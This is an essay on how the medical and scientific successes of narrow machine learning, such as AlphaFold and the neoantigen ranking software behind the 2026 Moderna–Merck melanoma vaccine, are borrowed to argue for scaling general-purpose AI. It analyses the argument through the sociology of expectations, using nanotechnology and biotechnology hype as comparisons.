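# How medical and scientific successes of narrow machine learning are used to win support for scaling general-purpose AI

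## What does it mean to borrow a promise from narrow machine learning?

Companies that build large AI models, and governments that support them, often defend the expense by pointing to medicine and science. They argue that because AI already predicts the shapes of proteins and finds tumours on scans, a much larger AI might cure cancer. But many of these successes came from smaller systems that specialists made for a single job, while the money goes to systems meant to do nearly any job.

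Machine learning software finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes out. A narrow machine learning system learns from one kind of data to do one kind of task. For example, a program that reads mammograms learns from breast X-rays that radiologists have labelled. It marks places on new X-rays that look like cancer, but it cannot draft a letter. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) gives another example, a program that learns from past load data how to cool a data centre cheaply but could not be used to put together a music playlist.

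A general-purpose model learns from very broad data and can then do many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The same model can draft a letter, translate it, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test. Scaling means making general-purpose models more capable by spending more on computing power, data and training. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a medical reason for scaling in a September 2025 blog post quoted by the AI publication Transformer: "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Developers often measure computing power by the electricity it draws, and ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

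Rehak divides AI systems differently, putting language models in the same class as chess programs and translation software and reserving the other class for a human-like universal intelligence that nobody has built. That is a fair warning against reading too much into "general-purpose". But the promises of AI companies depend on the range of tasks a system can do, and one model that writes letters, code and translations has a far wider range than one that reads mammograms.

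### The argument and its hidden premise

A promissory benefit narrative is a public account of future benefits that somebody uses now to obtain money, permission or patience. There is nothing unusual about these; any young drug company looking for investors has one. A borrowed promise is a promissory benefit narrative about general-purpose models whose evidence comes from narrow machine learning. Speakers rarely spell it out. Written as an argument, it goes like this:

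1. A narrow system delivered a benefit.
2. General-purpose models are relevantly the same kind of thing as that narrow system.
3. Scaling general-purpose models will deliver more such benefits.
4. Those benefits justify the money, the risk or the lighter rules.

The word "relevantly" causes most of the difficulty. Any two computer programs are alike in some respects, but only a likeness that helps explain the benefit supports the argument. If the mammogram reader works because hospitals had many labelled X-rays, then a chatbot is relevantly like it only if somebody has comparable data for the chatbot's task. Premise 2 is seldom stated, so nobody has to defend it. The audience infers it from one of four links.

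The most common link between narrow machine learning and general-purpose AI is a shared name. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that it was a marketing term from the start, used to present varied research problems to a funder as one field. The term now covers protein-structure predictors, Go programs, recommendation systems, face matching and language models. Bender argues that a single label suggests a single technology, and that a technology able to do all those things would seem able to learn anything. Sociologists call such a broad label an umbrella term. Rehak calls the loosest usage, which covers almost any digital product, "Zeitgeist AI", and cites a 2022 German report on public administration that found projects described as AI-based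 when they ran on conventional software.

Medical statistics can be loose in the same way. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese article on the progress of AI medicine, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has received more than 500 submissions for drugs and biological products with an AI component since 2016. That component may be a dose calculation or a quality check in a factory, and DeepTech points out that the figure does not mean AI invented 500 drugs.

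A shared method gives premise 2 more support. Many narrow systems and all the leading general-purpose models are neural networks, programs containing many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs fit the examples. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein shapes, uses a version of the attention mechanism that is central to language models. Bender grants that some of these systems have similar components but insists that each is purpose-built, since one type of algorithm can learn from many sorts of data but each trained system specialises in its own task. A defender of scaling can reply that sufficiently broad training data produces a system that does not specialise, and that general-purpose models are proof of this. The disagreement then depends on whether the method or the specialised data did more to produce the narrow success, and the answer may differ from one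 success to the next.

Sometimes the same company makes both the narrow system and the general-purpose one, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold and the Gemini models. Someone who admires AlphaFold may well trust Gemini too. That is reasonable as a judgement about the company's scientists, but AlphaFold's success is weak evidence of what Gemini can do in a laboratory.

The remaining link between narrow and general systems is shared hardware. Both can run on the same chips in the same buildings, which lets a speaker present a data centre as medical infrastructure, as Altman does in his sentence about ten gigawatts. But some of the standard prediction tools in cancer-vaccine research were trained on fewer than a hundred thousand laboratory measurements of binding, which takes far less than a gigawatt.

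### Two claims that sound the same

People also make two other claims about general-purpose models and medicine, and neither needs premise 2.

A forecast based on a general-purpose model's own record may be wrong, but it does not borrow a promise from narrow machine learning. The evidence concerns the right kind of system, though how far it extends remains uncertain. DeepTech illustrates this with forecasts that go from medical exam results to hospital use. Correct answers to exam questions show that a model can handle text of a certain form. Showing that it helps hospital doctors diagnose more accurately takes a prospective trial, which follows new patients forward in time.

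The other is a claim that a general-purpose model will operate narrow tools. On 18 August 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an experiment in which Claude ran a set of specialised models and research tools. DeepTech reports that Claude designed new proteins that bound to several targets. The narrow tools belong in the evidence for such a claim because the general-purpose model uses them. To judge the claim, one needs to know how much Claude added beyond what a human expert would have done with the same tools, and whether a larger Claude would add more.

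This type of claim is easy to exaggerate. In March 2026 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, promoted the story of a man who had used ChatGPT and AlphaFold to plan a personalised vaccine for his dog's cancer. Altman also shared it. According to The Decoder (2026), neither mentioned that there was no evidence the vaccine had worked.

### The cancer vaccine of August 2026

The day after Anthropic published its protein experiment, the drug companies Moderna and Merck announced that their personalised cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, had succeeded in a Phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage test that companies usually rely on when they request approval. The trial enrolled people who had had a high-risk melanoma completely removed by surgery. It met its main goal of lengthening the time patients live without the cancer returning, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Personalised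 cancer vaccine slows melanoma recurrence, suggest topline phase III results* (2026). The companies presented detailed results on 24 October. Hurt (2026) reported in National Geographic that the vaccine nearly halved the risk of recurrence and death.

Within days, many people in Silicon Valley were writing on X that cancer vaccines were "now being discovered with AI", a claim that Transformer called a huge stretch. Some of the press also credited AI, as in Bolt's (2026) headline, *AI Just Helped Create a Personalized Cancer Vaccine*. Ramesh (2026), in *Elon Musk says curing diseases is now a software problem*, first described AI as one step in making the vaccine, but a few lines later called the result a treatment "created by AI". Musk's own post instead credited artificial RNA, which he wrote "essentially makes curing diseases a software problem".

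After surgery, a laboratory compares the DNA of the tumour with that of the patient's healthy tissue to find mutations, often hundreds of them. Some mutations produce an altered protein fragment, called a neoantigen, that the immune system can learn to attack because healthy cells lack it. Most candidates are no use, because T cells, the immune cells that do the attacking, recognise a fragment only when one of the patient's HLA molecules displays it on the surface of a cell, and HLA molecules differ from person to person. Software therefore ranks the candidates, and the makers encode up to 34 of them in a single strand of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for building proteins. The patient's cells then make the fragments and display them to T cells.

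Machine learning is used at the ranking step. In announcing the Phase 3 trial, Merck (2023) described the neoantigen sequences as "algorithmically derived" but did not name a program, so the precise model is uncertain. One of the most popular tools of this type is NetMHCpan-4.0, a neural network that predicts whether a given fragment will bind to a given HLA molecule. Its developers trained it on 85,217 measurements of binding strength, together with data on fragments recovered from real HLA molecules. The review *Advances and Challenges in mRNA Cancer Vaccines* puts its accuracy at 0.85 to 0.90 for well-studied HLA types, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is less accurate for rare types, for which there are few measurements. NetMHCpan-4.0 is a clear example of narrow machine learning because it takes one sort of input and gives one sort of answer.

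A good binding score also doesn't show that a vaccine will work. Another review, *Personalized mRNA Neoantigen Vaccines in Cancer*, distinguishes between fragments that a computer predicts, fragments that tumour cells have been shown to display, and fragments that T cells have been shown to recognise. Mass spectrometry can confirm display, but confirming recognition requires tests on living T cells.

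Moderna's entry in the US trial registry, *Safety, Tolerability, and Immunogenicity of mRNA-4157 Alone and in Combination* (2017), gives 14 August 2017 as the actual start of the Phase 1 trial, the first test in people. (mRNA-4157 is an earlier name for the same vaccine.) That was more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The vaccine was already personalised. Early in that trial, Moderna said it had designed, manufactured and dosed a fully customised vaccine, according to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development. Merck announced the start of Phase 3 on 26 July 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the companies may have updated their software along the way. But they launched Phase 3 on the strength of a Phase 2b trial, whose main result they presented in April 2023. Because that trial measured cancer recurrence and reported only five months after ChatGPT's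 release, the companies must have designed its patients' vaccines well before the release.

Premise 1, that a narrow system delivered a benefit, is defensible only in a weaker form. Narrow machine learning was a necessary part of a treatment that worked. The Phase 3 trial compared the vaccine plus Keytruda, Merck's established immune therapy, with Keytruda alone. No group received a vaccine with neoantigens chosen by another method, so the trial measured the whole treatment and does not show how much the ranking software contributed. Some software was clearly indispensable, and the 2025 review *Individualized mRNA Vaccines in Melanoma* states that such a treatment could not exist without modern DNA sequencing combined with computer science. In *IR Insights*, his statement on the day of the result, Moderna's chief executive credits mRNA science and years of work by many teams and does not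 mention AI (Bancel, 2026). Atlantico's *Vaccin ARNm sur mesure pour le mélanome* (2026), a French commentary, describes AI's present role as making such a treatment practical and affordable at volume.

The argument fails at premise 2 because the ranking software is not a general-purpose model. Of the four links, only the name clearly connects the two. The makers are drug companies, and none is a frontier AI laboratory. Shared hardware is irrelevant for a tool of this size. If Moderna's program is a neural network like NetMHCpan, its method resembles that of general-purpose models only slightly, because it would have learned about HLA binding from binding measurements. The posts on X were true in that people did use something called AI, but they mislead readers who take "AI" to mean ChatGPT and its successors.

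Premise 2 could perhaps be repaired by showing that a general-purpose model now ranks neoantigens better than the specialised tools do. Premise 3, that scaling will deliver more such benefits, would still need its own support. Nine years passed between the first trial and the Phase 3 result. The last trial took three of them, because doctors had to enrol about a thousand patients and then wait to see whose cancer came back. That wait is a bottleneck that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Better ranking might raise the odds that a vaccine works, but it would not shorten the wait, because melanoma would recur no sooner in the comparison group.

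As for premise 4, the vaccine is a good argument for funding the tumour sequencing, binding measurements, mRNA manufacture and large trials that produced it. Bancel drew more or less that conclusion, and promised that Moderna would keep investing in mRNA science.

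## How do promises about a technology gather money and allies?

Moderna and its investors paid for years of trials before anybody knew whether their cancer vaccine would work. Most new technologies need money before they are proven, so the people seeking it have to make claims about the future. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study who makes these claims, who believes them, and what the believers then fund, build or allow.

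Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend studying predictions about the future instead of making them. In 1995, for example, this would have meant asking which company was predicting that surgeons would soon transplant pig hearts into people, whom it was telling, and what those listeners did next.

### Statements that change what they describe

The main claim of the sociology of expectations is that expectations are performative, meaning that a statement about the future can help bring about, or prevent, what it describes. In the classic example, described by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1948, depositors hear a rumour that their bank will collapse and withdraw their money, which causes the collapse. In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) similarly argue that expectations in laboratories and industries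 guide what researchers work on, attract investors and give each party a role.

Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* adds an economic mechanism called increasing returns. Some technologies improve with use because users gain experience, factories grow and cut their costs, and other firms make compatible products. A technology with many early believers can therefore pull ahead of its rivals, which may be abandoned even if they would have been better. Joly's example is farm research, where heavy commitment to genetically modified crops shut out methods based on ecology.

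The bank is a slightly misleading model, though, since a bank can fail just because depositors expect it to. Investors' belief in pig kidney transplants can fund the experiments, but it doesn't affect whether a kidney survives in a human body. Brown and Michael accept this, and write that promises can meet resistance from "recalcitrant materials".

Nerlich (2017) points out in *Promises, promises, promises* that in ordinary English a person who promises something takes on an obligation, whereas sociologists of expectations use "promise" to mean something closer to potential, as in "a promising young footballer". Nerlich's example is a Twitter argument about solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, said that the physicist David Keith had promised it would be cheap and technically easy. Keith could not see what he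 had promised, and the passage in question goes on to describe the dangers. Similarly, a developer who forecasts that AI will cure cancer may have committed to nothing, yet raise as much money as if the commitment were binding.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements. In 1998 van Lente and Arie Rip used the idea to explain the rise of membrane technology, the use of thin barriers that let some molecules through and hold others back. Engineers use membranes to take salt out of seawater, for example. The process has four steps:

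1. Somebody voices a promise. People with separate filtering problems begin to speak of one field, membrane technology, with a large future.
2. Others accept the promise and put it on an agenda, such as a ministry's list of priorities or a company's research plan.
3. The promise becomes a requirement. Funders expect the results that the researchers described, and a company or country with no membrane programme has to explain why.
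4. Funders provide money, posts and time, so that researchers need not compete at once with established methods. The researchers fill this protected space with projects, and use the results to support new promises.

A promise gains most of its force when it becomes a requirement. A sceptical official can safely ignore a promise that is only talk, but once it is on the agenda, ignoring it looks like negligence. Researchers also lose some freedom, because they then have to report progress towards a goal they may have described loosely.

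Van Lente also studied the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. A government in such a race can doubt that the technology matters much and still fund it because it fears that another country will develop it first.

According to Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, promises about membranes opened a space that dedicated research then filled, and membranes gradually came to do some of what people had said they would. But van Lente and Rip studied a field that survived, so their case cannot show how many promises fail before anyone puts them on an agenda.

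A requirement can also persist after projects meant to meet it fail. In the early 1990s, Al Gore and others promoted the "information superhighway", and government agencies and cities invested in projects under that name. According to Rip and Voß, the sociologist Kornelia Konrad found that when projects failed, the sponsors blamed particular circumstances and invested in more projects rather than reconsidering the promise.

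### Nanotechnology as an umbrella term

Membranes are a fairly specific technology, but promises about a whole area of science usually need an umbrella term such as "AI". Rip and Voß show how people create one, using the example of "nanotechnology". The word covers work at the scale of billionths of a metre, including much of chemistry, materials science and electronics.

An engineer named Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974, but it had little effect for a quarter of a century. Britain began a National Initiative on Nanotechnology in 1986 to make companies aware of the market, but could not get industry interested. The same year, Eric Drexler, who imagined machines that build things molecule by molecule, founded the Foresight Institute and attracted a following. Most scientists doing the relevant work were happy to call it materials science or chemistry.

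In 1997 Mihail Roco, the nanotechnology adviser at the US National Science Foundation, called a meeting to bring together projects scattered across government agencies. A working group of those agencies spent 1998 developing a shared vision. In June 1999 the chemist Richard Smalley told a committee of Congress that somebody needed to "put a flag in the ground" for nanotechnology. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in early 2000, and its promoters justified it with talk of a third industrial revolution.

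Other countries then compared their spending with America's and argued that they must not lag behind. Institutes put "nano" in their names, and scientists put it in their grant applications. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010, when 142 were still going.

Rip and Voß describe the announcement of 2000 as the moment when supply met demand. Scientists had research to offer, officials wanted something important to fund, and one word suited both. The British initiative of 1986 used the same word, but no body of scientists was pressing for money under that name, and no officials were eager to spend it. The comparison suggests that a label does not raise money by itself, though it covers only two cases, and much else differed between Britain in 1986 and the United States in 2000.

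Advocates of nanotechnology also applied the label to earlier work. Two Nobel Prizes now appear as landmarks of the field: the 1986 physics prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope and the 1996 chemistry prize for football-shaped carbon molecules. The press release and acceptance speech for the first do not mention nanotechnology, and both prizes became arguments for it only later. This resembles a borrowed promise, since advocates of a new programme drew credibility from work that scientists had done under other names. The borrowing was fairly well justified, however, because nanoscientists do use those microscopes and molecules.

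In the late 2000s, policy makers wanted value for the money they had spent, partly because politicians were pressing them. The Dutch consortium NanoNed, which ran from 2003 to 2010, could present its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, NanoNextNL, had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and politicians also pressed for 15% of its budget to go to risk-related research. Umbrella terms therefore help scientists get money for work they already wanted to do, but funders can later use those terms as a standard to hold them to.

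Britain's research councils publicised an estimate that products containing nanotechnology would add a trillion dollars to the world economy by 2015. Rip and Voß, writing in 2013, found that major innovations had been slow to arrive and that venture capitalists had started to withdraw. Nanotechnology did bring real advances in chips, coatings, dirt-repellent fabrics, tyres and tennis racquets, but these are modest compared with a third industrial revolution.

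### Revolutionary for investors, ordinary for regulators

Speakers can widen or narrow a broad label to suit the subject. In *Expansions of Nanotechnology*, Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues restate Rip's 2006 observation that people use "nano" for a very wide range of research when discussing promise, but say the technologies are not so revolutionary when discussing risk. Joly finds the same thing in genetic engineering. Promoters told investors and patent offices that it was brand new, but told worried citizens that people had been modifying organisms all along. Joly adds that listeners who hear both versions may stop trusting the speaker.

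Both versions can be true, because a coating may be new enough to patent and still pose only familiar hazards. The fault is choosing the version to suit the audience without saying which features are new and whether they affect safety.

Some people make large promises about AI while also offering reassurance about it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that AI could improve everything people care about, from education and science to the conduct of wars. When he dismisses the fear that AI will kill everyone, he describes it as mathematics, code and computers that people build, own and control. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) notes something similar in Sam Altman, who has assured investors that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, will eventually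 bring returns, and has also said that the world would mostly go on as before.

But AI differs importantly from nanotechnology in that several of its leading developers advertise its dangers. Altman warned the US Senate about them in May 2023. The nanotechnology establishment instead dismissed Drexler's molecular machines, the source of alarming stories about "grey goo", as science fiction. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that exaggerating the dangers also serves AI companies, by making their leaders look like the natural guardians of the technology. That may be true in some cases, though someone who was sincerely worried would give the same warnings.

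A few quotations show that the double way of speaking occurs in AI, but not how common it is. A better test would compare what each company tells investors with what it tells regulators about the same systems.

For borrowed promises, a change in how broadly a term is used matters more than a change in novelty. The term "AI" can include software that reads mammograms when people list its benefits, but refer mostly to general-purpose models when they ask for money to build data centres. No single speaker has to intend the switch, because a newspaper may report the benefits and a chief executive may later ask for the money.

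### Urgency, hope and distant promises

According to Joly, a promise needs both legitimacy and credibility. A promise is legitimate when other people have a good reason to accept it and give up some of their options, usually because the technology might solve a serious problem. It is credible when they have reason to think the technology will work. Past results and support from specialists and powerful allies help with this. The distinction explains why medicine is so useful for promoting general-purpose AI. The goal of curing cancer gives the promise legitimacy, and the success of narrow systems such as AlphaFold gives it credibility.

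Promoters often add urgency by saying that competitors are ahead or that delay is immoral. Joly quotes a December 2004 speech in which the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology listed what nanotechnology might do, including feeding the hungry, enabling the blind to see and eradicating diseases, and concluded that halting it would be unethical. Andreessen made the same argument about AI in a 2023 manifesto, which calls preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down a form of murder. The argument is valid if the technology will deliver the benefit, no other route would deliver it as soon, and going faster does not cause comparable harm, but a list of possible benefits does not establish any of these conditions.

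In France, researchers modified maize to produce gastric lipase, an enzyme for treating cystic fibrosis, and people accused opponents of genetically modified crops of keeping treatment from sick children. It then turned out that there were other ways to obtain the enzyme, and that the risk of contamination by the maize's pollen deserved serious attention. The children still needed treatment, but their need was a much weaker argument for the maize than it had seemed.

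According to Joly, many options usually narrow to one, which becomes the promise, then a requirement, and finally a necessity. By then, people who still prefer another option look like opponents of progress.

Brown's *Shifting tenses* (2006) describes a change in what people argue about, using two terms from Tiago Moreira and Paolo Palladino's work on clinical trials for Parkinson's disease. In a "regime of truth", people argue over present evidence, while in a "regime of hope" they argue over what might become possible. The two regimes depend on each other, and the same uncertainty can support arguments in either. If nobody knows whether a treatment works, one person can argue for stopping the research and another for paying to find out.

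Brown's main evidence is a report that the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller wrote in 1997 for EuropaBio, which represented biotechnology companies. The report was leaked to Greenpeace, which published it. The firm advised the industry to avoid public argument about environmental and health risks, which it called "communications killing fields", and to offer symbols of hope and caring instead of logic. Within about a year Monsanto, a EuropaBio member, was using the slogan "Food, Health and Hope".

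The document is unusually direct evidence of what one adviser recommended. The slogan fits the advice, but the order of events does not prove that Monsanto was following it. A single report also does not show that biotechnology as a whole moved from truth to hope. Regulators still demanded safety data, and drug companies still needed trials.

AI companies make a larger and vaguer promise than Monsanto's. Belsunces Gonçalves coins the term "deep hype" for promises that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Such promises are nearly impossible to check now. Because there is no product yet to compare with the promise, deep hype can sustain investment and attention for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades because people soon compare the product with the advertisement.

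Belsunces Gonçalves reads statements by AGI's promoters and sorts the uncertainties in them into nine areas, including what AGI means, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that AGI borrows credibility from the visible progress of generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. This is usually better justified than borrowing credibility from narrow medical systems, because generative systems are themselves general-purpose models and their improvement with size is direct evidence about scaling, though not about how far it will go.

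The concept fits some promises better than others. The claim that AI will one day cure all diseases specifies no date, disease or test, so nobody can prove it wrong. But some of the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves cites have dates. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and people will soon be able to check whether it has arrived if they can agree on a definition. Belsunces Gonçalves also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI for their partnership by profits of at least $100 billion, which could be checked against financial accounts.

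The paper also asserts that AGI is not technically feasible, which a study of speeches and blog posts can't establish. The relevant evidence is what the systems can do, and their abilities have advanced quickly since the paper appeared.

### Objections and predictions

The hype cycle is a simpler and familiar account, but it's a poor empirical model. The consultancy Gartner has published it since the 1990s as a curve on which excitement about a new technology rises to a peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and recovers as people learn what the technology is good for. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a 2016 review by Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert as criticising the model for being inaccurate and simplistic, and another study that treats it as a folk theory.

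Brown and Michael noticed that their interviewees judged how young a technology was by how excited people were about it, and then explained the excitement by the technology's youth. This circular reasoning can place any technology somewhere on the curve, and no observation could show that the placement was wrong. Joly objects on moral grounds that if disappointment is a natural phase, nobody has to answer for having raised people's hopes, including the hopes of people with incurable diseases.

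These criticisms do not apply to the sociology of expectations, a field that has produced many of the curve's critics. But the field has a related weakness. If a promise attracts money and the technology succeeds, a sociologist can say that the promise was performative, meaning that it helped bring about the success. If the technology fails, the sociologist can say that the materials did not behave as hoped, or that the promise provoked opposition. Because the account fits both outcomes, it does not help predict which will happen.

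The best reply is that the theory is about how promises attract money and allies, and that whether the technology works is a question for engineers and doctors. That is reasonable, but it means the theory can't show whether larger AI models will find cancer drugs, though it may explain why investors fund them.

A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits when people believe it. Altman benefits if people believe that more computing power will cure cancer, and Bancel benefits if they believe in mRNA, but Bancel also had a successful Phase 3 trial. A speaker's interest is a reason to examine the evidence, not to dismiss the claim. Critics may have interests too, such as books to sell or rival projects to fund. Brown and Michael also apply their theory to sceptics, since a scientist who says that a new field will disappoint helps to deprive it of support. They note that their own model can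 be analysed in the same way.

What the theory does offer is some predictions about who says what. Brown and Michael make two of them, and other work in the field suggests two more:

- **Confidence varies with distance from the research.** Brown and Michael take this from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called it the certainty trough. People who produce the knowledge see its problems, and people committed to a rival technology doubt it for their own reasons. The most confident are those in between, who use the results without having produced them.
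- **Claims are most revolutionary where a field is new and unstable.** Its promoters have to win over people with no existing reason to cooperate. Established fields rely more on planning and administration.
- **Larger promises provoke stronger opposition.** Joly suggests this, pointing to genetically modified crops, whose promoters said they would end world hunger and whose opponents replied with talk of conspiracy.
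- **General promises survive failure better than specific ones.** Belsunces Gonçalves draws on a 2013 comparison by van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine. If a technology has vague uses, its promoters can move on to another use when one disappoints.

Brown and Michael's evidence comes from interviews about xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. Nearly everyone they quote agreed that expectations had been too high in the early 1990s, when one British company predicted clinical trials in 1996. They disagreed about stem cells, the next exciting field. A biotechnology researcher at the institute known for cloning Dolly the sheep expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon did not, arguing that putting a pig's kidney into a person is unnatural but using human cells is not. The chair of a kidney patients' organisation said patients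 thought stem cells had overtaken animal organs.

The pattern fits the certainty trough, but Brown and Michael call it a small snapshot. They also say that scientists raising money speak confidently in public, whatever their doubts in the laboratory, because they are then acting as entrepreneurs. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because any confident scientist can be reclassified as an entrepreneur unless whoever runs the study decides beforehand how to tell the two apart. Telling them apart would take some care at AI companies, where the people who build the models often own shares. One could compare their internal documents with what they tell investors, or ask them for forecasts that stay anonymous until the date they cover.

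The prediction about general promises is easier to apply. If a drug fails its trial, a company that promised only that drug for one cancer has little else to point to, but a company that promised that AI will transform medicine can point to another drug, another disease or a larger model.

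## What did the medical and scientific successes show?

People usually cite AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-shape predictor, as the first example of what AI has done for science. Its success was real, and biologists understand fairly well why it succeeded. The strength of the evidence varies a good deal among the other successes people often cite, in mammography, hurricane forecasting, drug discovery and materials.

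### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can stick to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have an experimental structure, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

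Since 1994 researchers have compared methods of predicting protein shapes in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The assessors treated a score of 90 out of 100 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners' average scores rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

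Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report a median error along the protein's backbone of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best entry in the contest. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The contest covered only 87 protein domains (sections of a protein), so the team also tested the system on structures that laboratories had published after its training data ended. For 3,144 chains with no close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, larger than in the contest but still about the width of a carbon atom.

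AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another of how each pair of positions relates, and passes information between them through 48 blocks. A further stage turns the result into coordinates for the atoms. The program then feeds its output back through the network several times to refine it, and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

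Training one model on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips took about eleven days, including four for fine-tuning. The team trained five models, plus an earlier one whose predictions for about 350,000 proteins served as extra training examples. The experiments that led to the design would add to the computing used. Even so, the total was small compared with what developers were already using for large language models.

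### Three conditions

Transformer's August 2026 commentary calls protein structure one of biology's most tractable problems because DeepMind had a large, standardised dataset and knew exactly what the system should produce, and scientists already had ways to check the answers.

The dataset was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which structural biologists have contributed since the 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit a structure there before they could publish a paper about it. By 2021 it covered about 100,000 different proteins. As a crude estimate, repeating this work, which AlphaFold 2 relied on, would cost ten billion dollars at $100,000 per protein. AlphaFold 2 also used databases of billions of protein sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of these databases, its average score fell by 6.1 points.

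The output was a set of coordinates, so a computer could measure how far each prediction was from the experimental answer. This measurement was used to train the network and then to score its predictions in the contest.

These conditions made the success possible, but DeepMind's design mattered too. Every team in the 2020 contest could use the Protein Data Bank, and several used the largest sequence database, yet the runner-up's error was almost three times as large as DeepMind's.

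AlphaFold 2 does worse where one of the conditions weakens. Its accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. It is also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. Many proteins move, or change shape when a drug binds to them, so they have no single correct structure to predict. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison of about 100 structures, in which Terwilliger and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place.

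### What biologists did with the predictions

In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later it had released more than 200 million. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) announced that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind would share half of the prize for protein structure prediction. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer.

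Hill and Stein found that the number of experimental structures that structural biologists deposited hardly changed between AlphaFold's release and early 2024, even though the experiments are slow and expensive. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

Biologists were using AlphaFold's predictions to speed up their experiments. The most common method for determining a protein's structure, X-ray crystallography, produces a pattern of scattered X-rays from which researchers have to work out the structure. This is much easier when they start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers who had no similar protein were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this shortcut than those who had one. The gap has since fallen below ten points, and more than half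 of the structures without a similar solved protein now start from an AlphaFold prediction.

For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold to study how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction, which led the team to propose that three sperm proteins, including Tmem81, join up and recognise Bouncer. The team's experiments then confirmed this.

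To measure the wider effect, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021 with proteins that did not, and so gained far more information from AlphaFold. Excluding papers that report structures, the number of papers about the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. The solved proteins had at least nine times as many papers each to begin with, so the result depends on assuming that papers about both groups would otherwise have grown at similar rates, as they did before 2021. Papers about the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that it caused at least some of the relative increase.

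Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. Over three years, they found no relative increase in these tests for proteins with newly predicted shapes. The estimate is imprecise, because only about 1% of the proteins have any such tests and companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein tentatively suggest that knowing a protein's shape is not enough, because researchers first need to know what the protein does in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals.

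Other economists have asked whether AlphaFold leads scientists into unfamiliar territory or keeps them close to what they know. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicted confidently. Experimental deposits rose by 41% for fully covered proteins and follow-up work on already solved proteins by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the same 2021 release and were more optimistic. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Hill and Stein found that papers about what proteins do spread to neglected proteins, while Mohnen and Gans found that experimental structures clustered around familiar ones, and both can happen at once.

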